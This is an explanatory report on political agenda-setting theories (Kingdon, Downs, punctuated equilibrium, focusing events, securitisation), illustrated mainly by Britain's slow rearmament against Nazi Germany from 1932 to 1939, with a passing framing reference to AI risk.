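# Why Governments Treat Some Dangers as Urgent: The Rise of Hitler, Climate Change, Pandemics and AI Risk

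## How a problem becomes urgent for a government

In political science, the study of how governments come to work on some problems and not others is called agenda setting. The agenda is the set of problems that people in government are paying serious attention to at a given time. It is always much shorter than the list of things that could go badly wrong, and a danger can stay off it for years even while experts write to ministers about it.

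Seven historical cases show how differently governments respond to danger: Britain's response to German rearmament in the 1930s, the American response to the same threat, climate change, the ozone layer, the American swine flu programme of 1976, the first weeks of COVID-19, and spending on pandemic preparedness since 2005. In most of them, officials had a written warning early. Within weeks of a small outbreak at one army base in 1976, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole country. Scientific advisers told President Lyndon Johnson about the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1965, but decades of delay followed. Lack of information therefore explains less of the difference than one might expect, and much depends on what happens between the warning and the decision. The same question of why some warnings lead to action arises for AI risk, meaning here the danger of large-scale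 harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

### Importance, urgency and salience

A problem is important if a lot is at stake, and urgent if acting now is much better than acting later. A government can rightly think a problem important and still leave it until next year, for instance because the remedy is getting cheaper and the damage is barely growing.

Salience is how high a problem ranks against other problems in people's minds. People can worry about something whenever a pollster asks and never bring it up themselves. *Environment an enduring concern*, a review in *Resources* of a decade of American polls, found this pattern for pollution. Pollution had largely dropped off the lists people gave when asked to name the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection held up. Politicians would reach opposite conclusions about whether the public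 still cared, depending on which kind of poll they read.

### A rule for urgency

Urgency can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the extra loss if the government waits one more period and the danger turns out to be real, *S* what waiting saves, and *V* the value of what the government learns in the meantime. Then it should act now if

*p* × *L* > *S* + *V*.

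In an invented example of a fast danger, a new virus has a 10 per cent chance of causing a deadly epidemic. The epidemic would cost $20 billion if the government prepares today and $100 billion if it prepares a month from now. Preparing costs $3 billion, and in a month everyone will know whether the virus is spreading. Waiting adds an expected 0.1 × $80 billion, or $8 billion, in harm. It saves an expected 0.9 × $3 billion, or $2.7 billion, because the government won't have to prepare if the virus isn't spreading (a month's interest is small enough to ignore). The government should therefore prepare now, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that it will waste the money.

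Suppose a slower danger has a 90 per cent chance of occurring and would eventually do $1 trillion of damage. A year's delay would add only $2 billion to that damage, so the expected extra harm is $1.8 billion. The remedy costs $50 billion. Putting it off for a year saves $2 billion in interest at 4 per cent, and engineers will learn enough in that time to cut the cost by another $1 billion. Waiting therefore saves $3 billion, which is more than the expected extra harm, so under the rule the government should wait. The danger is not urgent this year, even though it is nine times as likely as the epidemic and ten times as large.

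Waiting may not remain the better choice. Suppose the gain from waiting stays at $3 billion a year, but each further year of delay adds 50% more expected harm than the year before. The expected extra harm rises from $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion to about $4 billion, so acting becomes the better choice in the third year, even if nothing visible happens that year.

Some remedies take years to build, so starting a year late means another year without the remedy, at a time when the danger may be at its worst. *L* has to include the effect of that delay. Officials learn from waiting only if the evidence arrives before the harm does. They never have these numbers, and in practice much of the argument is about *p* or about who will bear the cost of acting.

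### Theories of government attention

The rule sets out when a government should treat a danger as urgent. Political scientists have mostly studied when governments actually do, and they start from the premise that this differs from when they should. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) sum up the literature's basic insight that problems do not get attention simply because people think they are important.

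**Kingdon's streams.** The best-known account is in a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces it to the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon reduced this to three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that a problem can enter this stream through indicators (worsening statistics), feedback on existing programmes, or a crisis that draws attention to it. The policy stream holds the available remedies, which specialists may have developed long before anyone in power wanted them. The politics stream consists of the parties in office, the interest groups and the national mood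 as politicians perceive it.

Each stream develops at its own pace. Now and then a recognised problem, a ready remedy and favourable politics coincide, and a policy window opens for a short time. Someone still has to join the three, and Kingdon calls that person or group a policy entrepreneur. Policy entrepreneurs use their time and reputation to attach a remedy to a problem while the window is open. Part of their job is to interpret the problem, because, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis point out, the framework is meant for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco. Over five decades people have understood it as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful product that adults may choose to use, and as part of a public health epidemic, and each view makes a different remedy seem sensible.

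**Downs's cycle.** The economist Anthony Downs had already offered a possible reason why Kingdon's window closes quickly. His *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) argues that public alarm about most domestic "crises" follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, rather than changes in real conditions. In the first of five stages, the problem is bad, often at its worst, but only experts and interest groups are alarmed. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, and people are very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, they learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them, as smog comes from cars. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention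 for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought only some problems were likely to go through this cycle. Most people don't suffer directly from them (he put the sufferers at usually under 15 per cent of the population), they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves, or have stopped being so. He also thought that the agencies and programmes a government sets up during the alarm almost always persist after interest fades.

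Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, coded 2,071 events in which the American federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where they could compare both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after it than before. So attention seems to fall after a peak, but not back to where it began. The measure is rough because, as they admit, a government can reorganise an agency without changing what it does.

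**Punctuated equilibrium.** Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones start from the officials and not from the public. Their theory, as Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, set it out, goes roughly like this:

1. Leaders can deal with only a few issues at once. They leave the other issues to communities of specialists, who can handle thousands of them in parallel, out of public view.
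2. Sometimes a single interest dominates such a community. The theory's term for this is a policy monopoly, and a simple, attractive image of the policy props it up. American nuclear power, for instance, once stood for progress and expertise.
3. While the image holds, the monopoly dampens pressure for change, much as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature.
4. If opponents establish a different image (for nuclear power it was danger and environmental damage), new people feel entitled to intervene, and the issue moves up to the president and Congress. Each intervention now attracts more of them, and a modest push can produce a large change.
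5. Attention moves on, but the new institutions stay and become the next period of stability.

Their example is American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising, but the theory gives more weight to how press, public and congressional attention reinforced one another.

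Budgets fit the pattern fairly well. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports that spending in many Western democracies mostly changes in very small steps, with occasional large jumps, under both presidential and parliamentary systems. *The shape of the budget* (Cavalieri, 2025) describes European budgets in similar terms, with crises setting off the rare extreme shifts. The theory is much less informative about whether spending will rise or fall. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) summarises Cavalieri's results as showing that the eurozone crisis led to austerity and COVID-19 to investment. Large changes can also happen without a jump. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, grew gradually from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014, after inflation.

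**Focusing events.** Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's notion of an event that pushes a problem forward was too broad. Birkland's own definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, is much narrower. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. The last condition matters because it leaves officials no time to manage the news before the public hears it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed the dominant issues on the agenda in their field.

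Attention does not always lead to new law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but American school shootings repeatedly win attention and seldom change policy. COVID-19 took over the agenda even though it fits the definition poorly. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it was not sudden for American policymakers, was not confined to one place, and was known to health officials at least a week before the general public.

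**Securitisation.** In 1998, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies, described how an issue leaves ordinary politics altogether. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they argued that speakers turn an issue into a matter of security by presenting it as one of life and death, and that they can do this for the economy or the environment as well as for military matters. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) list three components of securitisation: the thing under threat, the actor who declares it to be under threat, and the audience the actor must persuade. If the audience accepts, measures that would normally be unacceptable become legitimate.

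Scholars disagree about what counts as successful securitisation. Floyd describes a dispute over whether it has really happened if no emergency measures follow. *A Methodological Discussion on Evaluating the Success of Any Securitizing Move* (2024) argues that securitisation theory makes everything depend on the audience's acceptance but doesn't define the audience clearly enough.

The five accounts overlap, but they lead one to expect different things from a historical record.

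| Account | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kingdon's streams | Warnings lie idle until a ready remedy and willing politicians turn up together | Major action with no remedy at hand or with hostile politics |
| Downs's cycle | Alarm, then fading interest once people see the cost, with the problem still there | Attention that stays high for years after the public knows the price |
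| Punctuated equilibrium | Long stability, then a jump out of proportion to any change in the danger | Steady adjustment in step with the evidence |
| Birkland's focusing events | Sudden, visible, local harm lifts a problem up the agenda | Similar events that regularly leave the agenda as it was |
| Securitisation | Exceptional measures after leaders present a threat to survival and the audience accepts it | Such measures without that language, or accepted language and no such measures |

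None of these five explanations is easy to refute. A historian who knows that a government acted can nearly always find a policy window to explain it. Birkland concedes with the word "potential" that nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw, and Wæver has said that "theories don't predict, people do". The best protection against hindsight is probably to establish when the remedy existed, when the event happened and when leaders began to talk of survival, and only then when the government committed money. Explanations based on psychology and electoral incentives compete with all five, and are easier to judge after the case histories.

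### Four levels of response

"The government responded" can mean almost anything, from a paragraph in a speech to conscription. Four levels make the cases comparable.

1. **Acknowledged.** A responsible official or public body accepts, in writing or in public, that the danger is real.
2. **On the leaders' agenda.** The head of government, the cabinet or the legislature spend their own time on it and don't leave it to specialists.
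3. **Funded.** The government commits new money to the danger, beyond what the routine budget already provides.
4. **Acted on at real cost.** The government accepts a price that voters or a powerful group will resent, such as higher taxes, a ban that hurts an industry, closed schools or a serious risk to its own survival in office.

The fourth level is needed because a government can reach the first three without doing much. Across fourteen studies, Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont find that crises raise hopes of transformation but often produce limited or merely symbolic results. It also matters whether money goes to relief or to preparedness, meaning spending and planning before a disaster. By DeLeo and colleagues' count, Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020. These laws paid for relief, testing and care, but did little to prevent the next pandemic.

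Governments don't always move through the levels in order, and reaching a high level doesn't prove that a government judged well. This report therefore uses a mix of cases, with dangers that developed over anything from weeks to decades. Several cases form pairs: two governments faced the same Germany, two environmental problems concerned the same atmosphere, and American officials faced two outbreaks 44 years apart. In 1976, officials raised the alarm about a swine flu epidemic that never came. The ozone case is an early success, in which governments agreed on limits while the science was still incomplete.

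These cases are far from a random sample. Britain and the United States are over-represented, partly because their archives and inquiries are so full. A worse problem is that most warnings that came to nothing have no written history, so even with 1976 included, the cases will tend to make warnings look more reliable than they are.

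## Britain and German rearmament, 1932 to 1939

Through the 1920s, British governments planned their armed forces assuming that no major war was coming. Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, and in February 1934 a committee of senior officials reported to the Cabinet that Germany was the long-term enemy to prepare for. War broke out in September 1939, so ministers had five and a half years' notice. They began to enlarge the air force within months of the report, but did not commit to equipping an army for war in Europe until February 1939.

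### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919, the Cabinet told the army, navy and air force to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would not fight a great war for ten years. This was reasonable at the time, since Germany had just lost a war and Britain was deep in debt. The rule was public, and Hansard (1924), the record of parliamentary debates, shows the prime minister explaining it to the House of Commons. Historians now think the rule made little difference to military budgets before 1924.

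The ten-year assumption became a bigger obstacle in July 1928, when Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), persuaded the Cabinet to make it renew automatically. The Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* told the services to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and service chiefs discussed strategy, had to review the assumption every year, and any department could ask for a review sooner. But these reviews only helped if somebody was willing to argue that war had become possible, at a time when nobody wanted to pay for one. In the spring of 1931, the head of the army told the committee that a bloc of states hostile to the peace treaties was emerging. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of the British official war history, reports that the committee reaffirmed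 the assumption in June.

Japan's actions ended the rule. Japanese forces moved into Manchuria in 1931 and attacked Shanghai early in 1932, and Britain found that it could not protect its interests there without risking a war it was unable to fight. The Chiefs of Staff, the professional heads of the three services, asked the government to cancel the rule and start meeting purely defensive needs at once. Britain's forces had many deficiencies. In 1914 the army could mobilise six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in under three weeks, but now it could manage only one infantry division and a cavalry brigade. A modern cruiser could outrange the guns of every port in the Empire.

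The Cabinet cancelled the rule in March 1932, but warned that this did not justify spending more without regard to the country's finances. It approved work on the naval base at Singapore and set up a committee on coast defence. The main effect on Britain's own defences was the transfer of an air squadron to Singapore.

### The Defence Requirements Committee

In April 1933, Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador in Berlin, sent London a long despatch on Hitler's book *Mein Kampf*. He explained that Hitler meant to rearm, take land in the east, and reassure Germany's neighbours until it was strong enough not to need to. Rumbold warned against hoping that office would moderate him. The despatch went round the Cabinet. Its warning looks accurate today, but ministers had to decide how much weight to give a book that Hitler had written years before he took power, and in which he had professed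 no quarrel with the British Empire.

Germany walked out of the League of Nations in October 1933, and in November the Cabinet appointed the Defence Requirements Committee. Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, chaired it, and the other members were the three Chiefs of Staff and the top officials of the Treasury and the Foreign Office. Their instructions were to deal only with the "worst deficiencies". They reported in February 1934 that Japan was the nearer danger but Germany was the "ultimate potential enemy". The army's General Staff thought Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939, which proved a very good forecast.

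The committee wanted about £71 million of capital spending over five years, roughly half of it for the army, which had suffered most from the spending cuts of the 1920s. Its main proposal was a force of four infantry divisions, a cavalry division and a tank brigade that could leave for the Continent within a month of war breaking out. The force was intended partly for air defence. If Britain and its allies held Belgium and the Netherlands, British fighters and observers could operate from there, and German bombers would have further to fly to London.

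Ministers accepted the committee's reasoning but not how it divided the money between the services. Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor, wanted to deter Germany with air power and thought the public would not accept an army meant to fight in Europe. The Cabinet cut the proposed total by about a third and the army's share by about half, and chose a larger air force than the committee had asked for. Those proportions imply that the army was left with somewhat less than £20 million over five years.

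The result, in July 1934, was Scheme A, a plan for 960 front-line aircraft at home by the end of 1938 or early 1939. It provided very little for reserves, so the air force would have had trouble replacing its losses after the first weeks of fighting. Scheme C followed in the spring of 1935, after Hitler wrongly told two visiting British ministers that his air force had already caught up with theirs. It raised the target to 1,512 aircraft by the spring of 1937, again with inadequate reserves. Of its 70 bomber squadrons, 30 would fly light bombers that could not reach a worthwhile target in Germany from British airfields. Another 20 could reach the Ruhr but not Berlin, and the Air Ministry had not yet found a satisfactory aircraft for most of the rest. *Disarmament and Rearmament* cites some evidence that the Germans saw the scheme as part bluff and part reassurance for the British public.

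*Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, from the official history of war production, shows that spending followed a similar course. Its figures cover equipment and stores but not pay or upkeep.

| Year ending March | Army (£m) | Navy (£m) | RAF (£m) | Total, with state arms factories (£m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1934 | 6.9 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 37.2 |
| 1935 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 9.9 | 42.6 |
| 1936 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 60.7 |
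| 1937 | 21.4 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 104.2 |
| 1938 | 44.3 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 182.2 |
| 1939 | 67.6 | 82.9 | 109.9 | 273.1 |

In the first full financial year after the committee reported, ending in March 1935, spending on equipment rose by only about £5 million, and in the following year by £18 million. Most of the growth came after that. The army's spending on equipment rose almost tenfold over the period, but from very little, and part of the money went on anti-aircraft guns and searchlights, which the army operated.

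Britain's total defence spending, including pay, was roughly £110 million in each of the financial years 1933–34 and 1934–35. It then rose to about £140 million, £190 million, £260 million and nearly £400 million in the four years to 1938–39. As a share of national income, it rose from about 2.5 per cent to 3, 4, 5 and then 7 per cent. By 1938–39, Germany was spending at least twice as large a share.

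### What held the money back

The slump was at its worst when the Chiefs of Staff asked for action in 1932, and the government had come to office to cut spending. Officials mostly believed that public extravagance had made the crisis worse. As trade recovered, the Treasury developed a more specific argument, which ran like this:

1. Britain cannot match Germany in a short war, but it can win a long one, through its navy, its overseas trade and its credit.
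2. For that it must enter the war with sound finances and be able to pay for imports.
3. Rearmament takes factories away from exports and draws in more imports.
4. Beyond some level, therefore, more weapons leave Britain weaker. Economic stability is a "fourth arm" of defence alongside the three services.

In 1937 the Cabinet asked Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the co-ordination of defence, to fit the services' plans to this argument. In his first report, in December, he ranked protecting Britain from air attack and protecting its trade routes first, defending the overseas empire next, and helping European allies last. According to Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, Inskip admitted that Britain might have to improvise an army if France were in danger again, and that people would then blame the government for not having provided one. The Cabinet accepted the report anyway.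 Two months later, in the Cabinet's *Defence Expenditure in Future Years* (1938), Inskip reported that the services' plans still exceeded the Treasury's five-year limit of £1,500 million. He put their cost at between £1,926 million and £1,968 million, and wrote that spending on that scale "would definitely impair" the stability on which defence relied.

Peden is fairly sympathetic to the Treasury. The economist John Maynard Keynes, whom the Treasury's critics like to cite, also thought the balance of payments was the real difficulty, and by the summer of 1939 rearmament was causing so much strain that ministers were considering near-wartime controls on private investment. But *Early Replacement* points out that officials never measured how many resources rearmament would take, and left the unemployed out of their calculations. The Treasury's argument also has a gap at its first step, because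 Britain could only win a long war if it and France survived the opening months, and the army, which might have helped France survive, had the lowest priority for funding.

Diplomacy gave ministers another reason to wait. After the Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, they felt they could hardly rearm while asking others to disarm. In a February 1934 memorandum, the air minister told the Cabinet that he was "gravely perturbed" because almost every other power was building up faster. But because the talks were still undecided, he asked for just two new home squadrons and aircraft for two others that existed only on paper (The National Archives, *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935*, 1935). By July the government was admitting to Parliament that Britain had reduced its arms "to a dangerously low level" in the hope that other countries would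 do the same (Hansard, 1934).

Britain also had too many possible enemies. Japan threatened its possessions in Asia, and after invading Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in 1935, Italy threatened the sea route through the Mediterranean. In November 1935 the Defence Requirements Committee warned that it was essential for foreign policy to avoid a war with Germany, Japan and Italy together. Money spent on an army for France could not be spent on the fleet. The idea of sending an army to France also reminded many people of the Somme and Passchendaele, where their relatives had died less than twenty years earlier.

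Some of the delay in air rearmament was defensible. In 1934 and 1935, manufacturers were moving from biplanes to fast, all-metal monoplanes, and the Air Staff did not want to fill squadrons with machines that would soon be obsolete. Waiting had real value (*V* in the rule for urgency), because a fighter ordered in 1937 was far better than one ordered in 1934. But waiting had no such value for factory space or trained gunners, which took years to build up and would have been useful whatever the design of the aircraft.

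### What ministers thought voters would accept

In October 1933, Labour won the London constituency of East Fulham by nearly 5,000 votes, overturning a Conservative majority of about 14,500. The Labour candidate had accused his opponent of wanting war, and Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, took the result as a vote against rearmament. Historians have since pointed out that housing and unemployment were also big issues in the campaign.

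The Peace Ballot of 1934–35 was a much larger test of opinion. Volunteers from the League of Nations Union, a campaign group, took a questionnaire from door to door and collected about 11.6 million replies. The sample was self-selected and the organisers had a cause to promote, but more than a third of British adults took part. These are the questions, slightly shortened, and the approximate share of all replies that said yes:

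| Question | Yes |
| --- | --- |
| Should Britain remain a member of the League of Nations? | 96% |
| Are you in favour of an all-round reduction of armaments by international agreement? | 91% |
| Are you in favour of abolishing all national military and naval aircraft by international agreement? | 82% |
| Should an international agreement ban the making and selling of arms for private profit? | 90% |
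| If one nation insists on attacking another, should the others combine to stop it by economic and other non-military measures? | 87% |
| And, if necessary, by military measures? | 59% |

Only about 20 per cent of voters in the Peace Ballot said no to military measures, though people often remember it as a pacifist vote. Most of the others who did not say yes left that question blank. The ballot included no question on whether Britain should rearm. The replies suggest a public that disliked an arms race but would consider fighting as part of a league of nations, which left a government plenty of room to argue for stronger defences.

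In a Commons speech in November 1936, Baldwin said that if he had called an election in 1933 or 1934 and campaigned for rearmament against Germany, he could think of nothing that would have made "the loss of the election from my point of view more certain". Churchill later presented this as a confession that Baldwin had put party before country. But Baldwin was talking about a hypothetical election, not the one he won in November 1935, when he asked for a mandate to repair the country's defences while promising that there would be "no great armaments".

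A sceptic might not take the speech entirely at face value, since it also moved the blame from ministers to voters. Some evidence supports this view. The air minister claimed in his 1934 memorandum that 74 per cent of the London and provincial press had endorsed the demand for an air force equal to any other. The Defence Requirements Committee had to urge ministers to tell the public about air-raid precautions, which officials had been studying in secret since 1925. There was real opposition in Parliament, where one speaker dismissed the first White Paper on rearmament as a lawyer's case (Hansard, 1935). But ministers made little effort to find out what an informed public would have tolerated, and without opinion polls, which began in Britain only in 1937, they had to guess.

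### The fear of bombing

Air attack was the one danger for which ministers felt able to ask for money. In 1922 the Committee of Imperial Defence had advised that several weeks of bombing might demoralise the population so badly that it would insist on an armistice. Baldwin told the Commons in 1932 that the bomber would always get through, which was a reasonable view given what was known then. Bombers were twice as fast as in 1918, so fighters had to take off while the enemy was still out at sea. The best available warning came from giant concrete "acoustic mirrors", which picked up engine noise but worked badly. Without warning, the fighters would have had to patrol constantly and would soon have worn themselves out. Britain therefore preferred bombers, which might at least deter an attack by threatening one in return.

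International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*, a teaching page, gives British officials' 1938 forecasts of the damage from bombing. They thought Germany could drop 945 tons of bombs on England in a single day and expected 50 casualties per ton, or about 47,000 dead and wounded a day. The Ministry of Health expected 600,000 deaths and 1.2 million wounded in the first six months. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in the whole war, a tenth of the forecast over a period more than ten times as long. Officials took the casualty rate from German raids in the First World War, which were thin evidence for a prediction about a whole country. They also assumed that Germany was planning a "knock-out blow" at the start of a war, though according to *Disarmament and Rearmament* they had almost no evidence for this.

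Even so, the fear led to a useful technology, radar. In January 1935 an Air Ministry scientist asked Robert Watson-Watt of the National Physical Laboratory whether radio waves could damage an aircraft or its crew, a version of the popular "death ray". Watson-Watt replied that they could not, but that they might reveal the aircraft's position. On 26 February he and his colleagues set up an improvised receiver near the BBC transmitter at Daventry while a bomber flew up and down, and on three of its four runs they detected echoes at up to eight miles. By July they could detect an aircraft at 25 miles, and before the end of the year the government had approved the first five stations of a chain along the coast. Radar changed the argument for fighters. According to Inskip's figures of February 1938, the air force planned 532 fighters instead of 420, with full reserves, while bomber reserves fell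 from sixteen weeks' supply to about nine.

The Cabinet was less consistent about the rest of the system. In 1935, air force planners wanted 456 anti-aircraft guns and 2,160 searchlights to cover the country from the Tees to the Solent. The government approved 136 guns and 1,008 searchlights, for completion by 1940. One reason was that the army could not have trained enough men to operate the full number. Ministers had cut the army's budget to spend more on air defence.

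So alarm about Germany was selective. Ministers had imagined an attack on British cities in great detail, and they paid early for protection against it. They did much less to prevent the defeat of France, which would give Germany airfields just across the Channel and make such an attack far easier.

### From the Rhineland to conscription

In February 1936 the British Cabinet approved its first serious air programme, Scheme F, which provided for more than 8,000 new aircraft over three years, with proper reserves and modern types such as the Hurricane and the Spitfire. In March German troops marched into the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that the peace treaties required to remain free of them, and Britain did not resist. The timing of Scheme F seems to have had more to do with the new designs being ready to order than with anything Hitler did in March.

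For two more years the government kept to a policy of not interfering with normal trade, and Inskip was still reminding the Chiefs of Staff of it in the autumn of 1937. By the spring of 1938 the air force had received only 4,500 of its 8,000 aircraft, and about 3,000 of the aircraft delivered came from older orders.

Germany's occupation of Austria in March 1938 made more difference. *Early Replacement* finds the first "real note" of urgency in high-level discussions of the air plans then. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, still objected that Britain could not reach the proposed figures unless it became a different kind of nation. But the government relaxed the rule on normal trade, and defence spending in 1938–39 was 50 per cent higher than the year before. By 1938 the government had also raised the standard rate of income tax from 4s. 6d. to 5s. 6d. in the pound (22.5 to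 27.5 per cent) and started borrowing for defence under a £400 million loan programme. In terms of the four levels of response, it was now accepting some real cost, though not yet for an army in Europe.

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia that contained the Czech fortifications. "Munich" later became a byword for giving in to aggressors. The Chiefs of Staff had advised that nothing Britain could do would stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, and in March the British Institute of Public Opinion had found that only a third of people wanted Britain to promise the country help. Crowds cheered Chamberlain, who was now prime minister, when he returned from Munich, but in an October poll 93 per cent said they did not believe Hitler's claim to have no more territorial ambitions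 in Europe. In February 1939, the institute asked about Chamberlain's policy. 28 per cent thought it would bring lasting peace, 46 per cent that it would keep Britain out of war until it had time to rearm, and 24 per cent that it was bringing war nearer. These polls were new and rather rough, but if they are anywhere near right, most voters had become more suspicious of Hitler than their prime minister was.

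After Munich, factory capacity was the only limit on air rearmament, but the army had to wait a few more months. Ministers changed their minds partly because the French, who had lost the support of the Czech army, demanded a bigger British effort on land, and partly because they received a run of false secret reports in January 1939 that Germany was about to attack the Netherlands. On 22 February Chamberlain reluctantly agreed to equip the regular army's expeditionary force for war on the Continent, with the first two divisions ready to embark within 21 days of mobilisation.

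This was three weeks before German troops entered Prague on 15 March, so the occupation cannot have caused it. The occupation did destroy the idea that Hitler only wanted to bring Germans into one state, and the British government's commitments multiplied within six weeks. On 28 March Chamberlain decided to double the part-time Territorial Army from 13 divisions to 26. On 31 March he promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence, although Britain had no practical means of defending it. In April, four months before the war, he announced conscription, which Britain had never had in peacetime and which his government had promised not to introduce. Labour and the Liberals voted against it.

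### What were ministers trying to do?

The oldest explanation is that Baldwin and Chamberlain misjudged Hitler. *Guilty Men*, a 1940 polemic, treated this as a personal failure. In *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament policy, Gibbs objects that neither man duped the Cabinet or the country, that appeasement expressed a national attitude, and that the Chiefs of Staff largely supported it. His objections spread the responsibility more fairly, but they don't show that the judgement was right.

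Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, reject this. They define appeasement as sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term, whether to settle grievances for good, to calm a lesser enemy in order to face a greater one, or to buy time. They argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat, believed by 1936 that the military balance already favoured Germany, and were delaying an expected confrontation until rearmament had shifted the balance back. Andrew Barros, Talbot Imlay and Evan Resnick replied in the same journal, in an exchange titled *Correspondence* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009).

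Considerable evidence supports the idea that Britain needed time to rearm. Officials warned in 1934 of a war in 1938 or 1939, and the RAF's expansion under Scheme F was due for completion in 1939. Britain would have had very few modern fighters in a 1938 war, since that spring the Hurricane was only just entering service and the Spitfire was not yet in production. HistoryNet goes further, calling the armies that might have stopped Hitler in 1936 or 1938 a fantasy. Britain did use the time, and in 1940 it built about 50 per cent more aircraft than Germany, according to Prospect's *Myths of appeasement*.

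But the debate treats when to confront Germany and how fast to arm as one decision. The need for time is a reason to postpone a confrontation, but not to arm slowly in the meantime. A government that expected war in 1939 would surely not have protected normal trade until March 1938. *Early Replacement* concludes that until the end of 1938 the assumptions behind rearmament "were not those of an eventual war". Bouverie (2019), in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, adds that when colleagues pressed Chamberlain after Munich to speed up rearmament, he answered that he had brought back peace. This is a little hard on a government that had just lifted the financial limits on the air force, but his answer doesn't suggest that he saw Munich as a way to gain time. Germany also used the year after Munich, and gained the Czech armaments industry. Whether the delay helped Britain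 on balance is a separate question from whether anyone intended it to.

The political scientist Christopher Layne's account fits the budget better. He sees Chamberlain as pursuing deterrence with limited means. British bombers would threaten Germany with unacceptable damage, fighters and radar would prevent a knock-out blow, and Hitler would face a long war that the British Empire was better placed to win. This explains why the air force and the navy came before the army, and why Inskip counted financial stability as a deterrent. It explains the choice of aircraft less well. Bombers that couldn't reach Germany were unlikely to deter a government that had spies and could calculate the planes' range, and British officials admitted in 1935 that Scheme A had failed to slow German rearmament.

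Peter Trubowitz and Peter Harris emphasize domestic politics. They argue that leaders appease when countering a foreign threat would take money they badly want for something else. Chamberlain led a party that cared about low taxes and economic recovery, and he had social reforms of his own to protect. Simon's remark about a different kind of nation supports their argument, as does how quickly limits vanished in 1939, which suggests that many of them had been political choices. But domestic pressure can't easily explain why Chamberlain remained so hopeful about Hitler in private.

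Keren Yarhi-Milo compares British judgements of Nazi Germany's intentions with two American cases from the Cold War. She finds that leaders trust vivid personal impressions and whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence services mostly count weapons. After Chamberlain first met Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who would keep his word. The air staff, meanwhile, were counting bombers. Neither method was much good at predicting what Hitler would do next, and Rumbold had arguably come closer in 1933 by reading Mein Kampf.

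Judging by the dates, I think the officials of 1934 and Chamberlain in 1938 had different aims. The officials wanted time to rearm. Chamberlain hoped for a lasting settlement and treated rearmament as insurance in case he did not get one, so he rearmed less than he would have if he had expected the settlement to fail. Peden similarly says that ministers would probably have taken greater economic risks in 1938 if they had known that war would come in September 1939.

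### Churchill's warnings

Churchill, who was out of office from 1929 until the war began, was right in his main warning. He said early and often that Hitler's Germany was dangerous and that its air force would overtake Britain's. By early 1938 the Air Ministry credited Germany with 1,080 long-range bombers and expected its lead over Britain to widen.

Churchill's figures were much less reliable. In November 1934 he told the Commons that the German air force was already approaching equality with the RAF. Baldwin replied that the RAF had 880 front-line aircraft, 560 of them at home. German records suggest that five weeks later the Luftwaffe had 146 aircraft in its squadrons and several hundred more on hand, many of them missing engines or other parts. Churchill also predicted that a week or ten days of heavy bombing would kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 people in London, so he shared the exaggerated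 fear of bombing that drew money away from the army. He had also made the Ten Year Rule renew itself, although he was not in the government that reaffirmed it in 1931.

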